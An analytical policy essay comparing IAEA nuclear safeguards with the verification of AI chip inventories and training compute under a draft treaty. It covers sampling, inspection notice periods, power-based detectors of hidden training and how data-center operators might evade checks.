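Cameras work well at a reactor because moving fuel is slow and conspicuous. Staff must first remove the reactor's cover, which a camera can record. In a large data center, technicians carry parts in and out all day, and a camera might not show whether a box contains an accelerator or a fan. Nuclear sites can also use radiation detectors at their exits, but chips give off no signal to detect.

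*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes a well-known arms control case in which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned missile. An accelerator weighing a few kilograms would fit in a backpack, so guards at a data center would have to search people as well as trucks.

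Chips are easier than nuclear material to check at many sites at once. If they have secure device certificates, inspectors could send each one a request within the same few minutes, and no chip could answer from two places. This check would cover only chips that are switched on and connected.

The IAEA's "mailbox" system could help inspectors keep track of repairs. At some fuel plants, operators send operating data to a secure electronic mailbox every day, and inspectors compare it with what they find on a surprise visit. A data center could report replaced chips in the same way. It would then have about one unreported replacement at any time, compared with up to 111 under the draft treaty's 90-day updates. The operator would also have to record each repair before knowing whether inspectors were coming.

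### Access to any server

A random sample loses its value if the operator has time to fix the defects or can keep inspectors away from them. Suppose 125 of the site's 12,500 servers are missing, the operator has them nearby, and six pairs of technicians are working in shifts, with each pair able to reinstall one server an hour. The table shows how many servers they could put back within each of the IAEA's minimum notice periods.

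| IAEA visit | Minimum notice | Missing servers put back |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection of most facilities | One week | All 125 |
| Routine inspection where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent | 24 hours | All 125 |
| Additional Protocol visit | 24 hours | All 125 |
| Additional Protocol visit to another part of a site during an inspection there | Usually 2 hours | 12 |
| Unannounced inspection | None | None |

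With two hours' notice, 113 servers would still be missing, and the sample of 297 would have a 93 percent chance of including at least one of them. A day's notice would leave time to return them all, reducing the chance to zero. Nuclear material can be harder to return in time, since a state may already have processed it. A data-center inspection would therefore need notice of a few hours at most, but the IAEA's standard agreement allows only a portion of routine inspections without warning.

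The standard agreement also limits how much the IAEA may inspect. The ceiling is 50 person-days a year for a reactor or a sealed store, and at least 450 for a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent. Monthly visits to the site with 100,000 accelerators would take about 384 person-days a year, so its operator would have to accept nearly as much inspection as governments allow at some of their most sensitive nuclear plants.

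Cloud companies have good reasons to resist physical inspections. A visitor with access to a machine could plant something in it, and a company may have promised its customers that no outsider will touch the machines they use. Moving a customer's work to another server before a test also takes time, which gives a dishonest operator an excuse for delay.

Under the IAEA's "managed access", a state can ask for arrangements that protect commercial information or sensitive technology, as long as inspectors can still do their job. The closest precedent for a data center may be a uranium enrichment plant, where the centrifuge design is secret. Inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only for agreed activities such as looking around, measuring radiation, taking samples and checking seals. An inspector in a data center could similarly choose any server but run only an agreed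 test.

Closed areas are harder to allow. The 125 missing servers are 1 percent of the site, so an operator who could keep inspectors out of one small hall could hide the whole diversion there, and every server outside it would pass. Inspectors would need a way to check the closed hall, perhaps with screens over equipment they must not see. Otherwise they would have to assume that everything declared there was missing.

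Military computing makes inspection much harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the openness needed to prove compliance may make a state less secure. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover that work anyway. Nuclear safeguards avoid part of this problem because a state may withdraw material from safeguards for permitted military uses, such as submarine propulsion, after making arrangements with the IAEA. A similar exemption for military data centers could defeat an AI agreement, since the exempted chips could carry out the training it forbids.

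### Instruments the operator can influence

A can of plutonium emits neutrons that the operator cannot switch off, and inspectors count them with their own detector. But a chip's response reaches inspectors through firmware, software and cables that the operator may control.

Before the IAEA uses an instrument, specialists look for ways to tamper with it. Its data must include proof that they are genuine and came from that device. If someone compromises a security-critical component, the IAEA cannot use the results to draw its own conclusions. A chip that reports its own identity is both the item being inspected and the instrument, and most chips now in use would have trouble meeting this standard. Baker and colleagues think built-in security features could eventually give the most precise evidence, but they warn that states might have to replace insecure chips.

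Equipment outside the chip avoids some of this. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a probe clamped to the power supply of an H200. The inspector would own the probe, and the experiment assumes that the operator cannot touch it. This is the nearest equivalent to a neutron counter, whose reading depends on the plutonium in the can. But a chip's current depends largely on the program it is running, so the probe reveals more about what the chip is doing than about which model of chip it is.

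### What is easier with chips

In several respects, chips suit the IAEA's methods better than nuclear material does. An accelerator can keep one identity from manufacture to destruction. Uranium passes through several chemical forms, and no one can track a particular kilogram once a plant mixes it with other uranium.

Chip accounts also use whole numbers, so measurement error can't explain a gap of three accelerators. Either three are missing or the records are wrong. The exception is the chip factory, where some dies fail their tests and inspectors would have to check that the rejects were really scrap.

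The small number of manufacturers is perhaps the greatest advantage. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that TSMC, besides making processors, dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to memory, and that only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could register every new accelerator before it left this supply chain. Uranium, by contrast, comes from mines in many countries, and the IAEA's full procedures begin only when it is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Governments could also stop chip production if tracking failed, although that would be an extreme step.

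### Misuse without diversion

An operator can train a forbidden model without removing any chips from their racks, whereas a diverter has to take plutonium out of the store to make a nuclear weapon. At the speed assumed in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 100,000 H100s would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. Inspectors could spend four days at the site and find every accelerator present and correctly described without detecting that such a training run had taken place.

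The operator could also spread the work across the site's accelerators. Using 1 percent of the site's computing time gives the same capacity as removing 1,000 accelerators and leaves no empty slots for inspectors to find.

Nuclear facilities can be misused in place too. A state can put undeclared uranium into a reactor to make plutonium, or use an enrichment plant to enrich uranium beyond the declared level. The IAEA looks for this with power monitors at some research reactors and surprise visits to enrichment plants. But such misuse creates new nuclear material that the state must store or move and that can leave traces, whereas training an AI model creates a file that the operator can encrypt, copy and send abroad.

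The purpose of a data center's work is also harder to judge. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors at a plutonium store only have to establish whether the material is there.

### Evidence of what chips compute

Researchers have proposed many ways to check how operators use chips. Baker and colleagues group the main ones into six layers, each of which could provide separate evidence.

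| Source of evidence | What it could add to an inventory | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A record of the programs it ran | Suppliers that a rival does not trust |
| Taps on the network between chips | A comparison of the traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of how much computing took place | Inspectors need trusted computers to rerun some of the work |
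| Whistleblowers | Reports of hidden or forbidden projects | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in the operator's account | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the operator's consent | Other countries may be unable to check it |

The methods that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical methods until research has made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-center computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. In one of their schemes, data centers would contain simple verification devices, and both sides would use a separate computing center, which each had checked, to analyze secret data without revealing it.

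*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash (a short code that changes if the data change) of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. Inspectors could then confirm that the cluster had done no undeclared work, without reading the data during normal operation.

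Power measurements have produced some of the most concrete results. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from the H200 and built a detector from recordings of permitted work, in which the chip generated text, read prompts or idled. The detector was designed to flag anything unlike those recordings, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, even when the training was disguised in one of five ways, such as by alternating it with permitted work. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

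The experiment used a small model on a single chip, and false alarms could be a serious obstacle at full scale. If 100,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 11,000 an hour. They would need a much stricter alarm rule or a way to combine the signals from many chips. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but may have an innocent explanation.

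The recordings of permitted work are also vulnerable to tampering. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed training that ran alongside permitted work, and it raised no false alarms that might have revealed the tampering. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the detector by running disguised training themselves.

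A detector could also monitor a whole site's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests this on simulated data by looking for the regular rhythm of training steps, and catches most disguised long runs within a day. That would be soon enough to stop a run on 1,000 H100s, which would need 12 days to reach the draft treaty's limit, but too late to stop one that used the whole site.

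Attribute sampling could still help detect a forbidden run. If the run used 1,000 of a data center's 100,000 accelerators, inspectors who put probes on 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of probing at least one of those 1,000. But the operator could see the probes and run the forbidden work on other accelerators. Inspectors would have to hide the probes, move them unpredictably or put one on every accelerator.

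Interpreting this kind of evidence also takes more expertise than reading serial numbers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. After studying 33 arms-control treaties, they recommend continuous monitoring as the main layer for AI, with on-site inspections as a backstop. That seems right for an agreement about training, because inspectors who visit monthly can learn little about the days in between.

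### The case for counting anyway

The usual reply is that inspectors need an accurate inventory before they can verify use. They cannot attach a probe to a chip they do not know about, and the traffic-recording proposal explicitly leaves undeclared chips to other methods. *How to Catch a GPU* similarly argues that if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, they monitor only the computing power that governments choose to show.

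Errors in the inventory also carry over into the accounts of what chips have done. A 5 percent understatement at this site would hide the equivalent of 5,000 H100s, which could reach the draft treaty's limit in a little over two days.

The value of sampling the inventory also depends on monitoring what the declared chips compute. Without that monitoring, an operator has little reason to smuggle 1,000 chips to a secret building, because training at the declared site is faster and carries no more risk. Sampling becomes most valuable once monitoring makes cheating at the declared site risky. Even without monitoring, it is useful for enforcing rules about who may possess a chip, such as export controls, because a missing accelerator can be a violation whatever it computes.
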